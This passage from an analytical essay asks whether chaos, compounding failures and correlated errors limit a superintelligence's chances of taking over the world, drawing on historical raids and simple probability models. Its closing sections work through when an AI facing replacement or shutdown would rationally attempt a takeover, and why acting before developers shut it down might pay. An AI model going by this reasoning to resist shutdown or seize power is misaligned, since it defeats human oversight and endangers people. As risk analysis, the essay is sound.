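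Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities from covert ones. A state can openly threaten others with its nuclear weapons, but a drone swarm hidden by an AI company is useful only while the government doesn't know about it. So a state can build up a large margin in the open, while a company or an escaped AI usually can't. Pimpale also asks how long someone would need to control a superintelligence to win. A rogue employee might have only a few hours, which leaves little time to correct mistakes.

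### A rescue that needed six helicopters

In April 1980 the United States tried to rescue the Americans held hostage at its embassy in Tehran. Eight helicopters flew from an aircraft carrier towards a landing site in the desert about 600 nautical miles away. The mission needed six, but only five were usable at the landing site, so the commanders called it off.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) found secrecy had weakened the plan in several ways. Without that constraint, a planner would probably have asked for 10 to 12 helicopters. If each helicopter had an independent 85% chance of arriving in working order, the chance of having at least six would be 89% with eight helicopters and 99.7% with 11.

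The helicopters' troubles weren't all independent, though. One landed early because of a rotor-blade warning, but the other seven flew into the same clouds of dust. The mission's weather documents included a table of how often such dust occurred, but the pilots didn't know about it because planners had kept the forecasters away from them to protect the mission's secrecy. The crews also kept radio silence, and one pilot with faulty instruments turned back a few minutes before he would have left the dust. He later said he would have continued if he had known that the air ahead was clear.

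According to a government memo published by the State Department, the report was too hard on some aspects of security but right that secrecy had made most of the other major problems worse. This failure is therefore only weak evidence about chaos. A short radio message might have saved the mission even without a better weather forecast. The reviewers thought a more precise security plan would have allowed most of the improvements they identified, so a more intelligent planner might have kept the secret and sent more helicopters. But they also said that even all the improvements together could not have guaranteed success.

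Secret and sudden attacks sometimes work. In *Spec Ops*, a study of eight raids, the US Navy SEAL commander McRaven argues that a small force can reduce friction through surprise, speed and a simple, well-rehearsed plan. In 1940, 69 German commandos landed gliders at the Belgian fort of Eben Emael and gained a decisive advantage over 650 defenders within five minutes, which left little time for small errors to grow.

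Taking a fort is much easier than taking over the world. The Belgians fought on for another day, and McRaven stresses that attackers have to keep their advantage after they gain it. The raiders he studied also had governments behind them, with almost unlimited resources and the best available intelligence. Even so, when American troops raided the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam in 1970, they carried out the raid almost flawlessly but found no prisoners, because the North Vietnamese had moved them weeks earlier (Small Wars Journal, 2025).

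### Ten stages and three tries

Suppose that a takeover plan has ten stages, each with a 90% chance of success, and that a single failure ends it. The chance that the whole plan works is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If the planner gets three independent tries at each stage, the chance of failing a stage falls to 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The chance that the whole plan works is then

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99

Having several paths also helps. If a planner can try five independent paths, each with a 35% chance, the chance that at least one works is

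1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.88

AI systems have already used repetition to get through extremely long tasks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. Their system asked an AI for the next move again and again, and made a move only when one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is independent and has a probability p of being right, the right move wins with a probability of at least

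1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

An AI that gets each move right 99% of the time would usually make a mistake within the first few hundred moves. If it votes repeatedly on each move until one option leads by three votes, it has about a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that chance to about 99%.

Voting works because each step is small and the right move is more likely than any particular wrong one. The copies also vote before the move is made, so a wrong vote does no damage. Much of a takeover would be different, because voting can correct one copy's mistakes but can't supply a fact that none of the copies has. If a thousand copies of an AI have the same wrong information about where a submarine is, they will vote for the wrong place.

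### When failures share a cause

Repeated attempts by the same AI are far from independent. Fithian and Nguyen looked at sets of attempts, where each set came from one AI working on one software task. In 83% of the sets, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if they had been independent.

This makes retries much less valuable. Suppose that half of the failures at each of the ten stages have a cause that would make every try fail, such as a false belief about the enemy's defences. Three tries per stage would then raise the overall chance of success from 35% to only 60%, instead of 99%, and even a thousand tries per stage would leave it at about 60%.

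Different paths can also fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 30% chance that other governments discover the plan and destroy the AI's data centres, which would block all five paths. If each path otherwise has a 50% chance of working, independently of the others, its overall chance is 35%. The chance that at least one works is then 68%, compared with 88% if each path had the same 35% chance but all five failed independently.

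Opponents who learn reduce the planner's chances even more. If each failed attempt makes defenders careful enough to halve the next path's chance of success, the five paths have chances of 35%, 17.5%, 8.8%, 4.4% and 2.2%. Together they give the planner a 54% chance, and endless further attempts would raise it to only 55%. The planner can learn from failure too, if it survives. It could also try every path at once, before anyone could react, but that would take far more resources and be easier to discover.

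Shared causes can also make a plan more likely to work than the multiplication suggests. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an AI's risk of failure might stay constant throughout a task, like a radioactive atom's risk of decaying. An AI that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete 80% of tasks about a third as long. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the risk falls as a task goes on.

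In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) showed that the usual data can't establish that an AI's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. If some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, the AI fails most of the hard ones early, so the risk can seem to fall even when it stays constant within each task. Zhao then used repeated attempts at the same tasks and found no evidence that the risk falls. For five leading models, Zhao found some evidence that it doesn't fall, but only under assumptions that the data couldn't confirm.

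The same illusion can arise with takeover plans. Suppose that half of all plans are sound, with a 99% chance of passing each of ten stages, and half have a hidden flaw that cuts this to 50%. The average chance of passing the first stage is 74.5%, and raising that to the tenth power gives 5%. But a sound plan passes all ten stages 90% of the time and a flawed one almost never does, so the true chance is 45%. The first calculation gives too low a figure because it ignores that a plan that has passed several stages is probably sound.

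Forecasters have underestimated real events in this way. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that he had to clear six hurdles and had at best a 50% chance at each. By late March, Trump had cleared four. On Silver's original figures, his chance would then have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

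### Who has to prove what

One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs to find only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every strategy fails. Other critics of the argument from chaos see no good reason to think that people have already found most of the patterns worth exploiting. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that the remaining patterns are enough for world domination.

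Sceptics reply that the other side should have to describe one complete path. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists gaps in the usual argument that AI could overpower humanity. One is that nobody knows how far AI could exceed human skill in the tasks that matter, although Grace guesses by a lot. She also warns against comparing an AI with a single person. The project that built the first atomic bombs took about 100,000 people several years, so an AI somewhat more intelligent than one person would not come close to matching it.

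Pimpale has set out to examine the possible paths one by one, including a disarming nuclear strike, drone swarms, chemical and biological weapons, industrial capture, social engineering, cyberweapons and nanotechnology. The list ends with "unknown unknowns", which nobody can examine. But Pimpale expects the first dangerous path to use technology that people can already imagine, because an early superintelligence would probably reach that first. H. G. Wells, for example, described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about 30 years before anyone built one. If Pimpale is right, sceptics may have a manageable number of paths to test, at least at first.

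To show that chaos makes domination impossible, someone would have to rule out every path, which nobody has done. Those who argue that a superintelligence would probably succeed have to defend the odds of at least one whole path, or explain why a good one probably exists even though nobody can describe it. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without knowing which moves it will play, but that is because the program has a record in a great many games, and no AI has a record of taking over the world.

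Both sides can also mislead themselves by how they count stages or paths. A sceptic who splits each of the ten stages in two, and still gives every stage a 90% chance, cuts the plan's chance of success from 35% to 12% without learning anything new. Someone who expects a takeover can list ten paths instead of five and raise the chance that at least one succeeds from 88% to 99%.

A government can decide whether to guard its data centres without settling this argument, since even a 5% chance of a takeover would justify heavy security.

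### Whom unpredictability helps

Chaos makes the future hard to foresee for defenders as well as attackers. Defenders still have an advantage at first, because they only have to prevent a takeover, and a random disturbance is more likely to ruin a complicated plan than to complete it. But after a takeover, the new ruler defends the existing order, and the same kind of disturbance may ruin plans to remove that ruler.

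Unpredictability may also favour whoever reacts faster. Suppose the errors in each side's picture of a crisis double every day. A committee that meets weekly lets its errors grow 128-fold between meetings, while an AI that takes new measurements hourly lets them grow by only 3%. To keep its errors as small as the AI's, the committee would need measurements about 124 times as accurate.

Grace suggests that AI agents might have a large advantage over people with AI tools when a strategic situation is changing quickly, but not in big one-off tasks such as advanced science. This weakens the argument that people aided by AI could compete with AI agents, because chaos may make quick reactions more useful and long-range planning less so. Defenders could let their own AI respond without human approval, but they would have to trust it.

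Grace also notes that being slightly better than the opponent can be enough in a contest. A small advantage could matter a great deal even if neither side can see far ahead. But the more luck the contest involves, the more often the weaker side will win.

Poor odds will deter some actors and not others. If an actor would gain G by succeeding and lose L by failing, an attempt is worthwhile on average only if its chance of success is greater than

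L / (G + L)

A prosperous country might lose ten times as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, so it would need at least a 91% chance of success. An AI that expects its developers to replace it tomorrow has little to lose. If it would lose only a hundredth as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, a 1% chance would be enough. Pimpale similarly warns that threats of retaliation may not deter terrorists and dictators who don't care about their own lives or their citizens' lives.

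Waiting for better odds can be risky too. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is a 70% chance that a rival overtakes it or its developers shut it down before then. Waiting gives it only an 18% chance, so acting now is slightly better. The attempt would probably fail, but if it involved attacking a nuclear power's weapons, the retaliation could still destroy cities.
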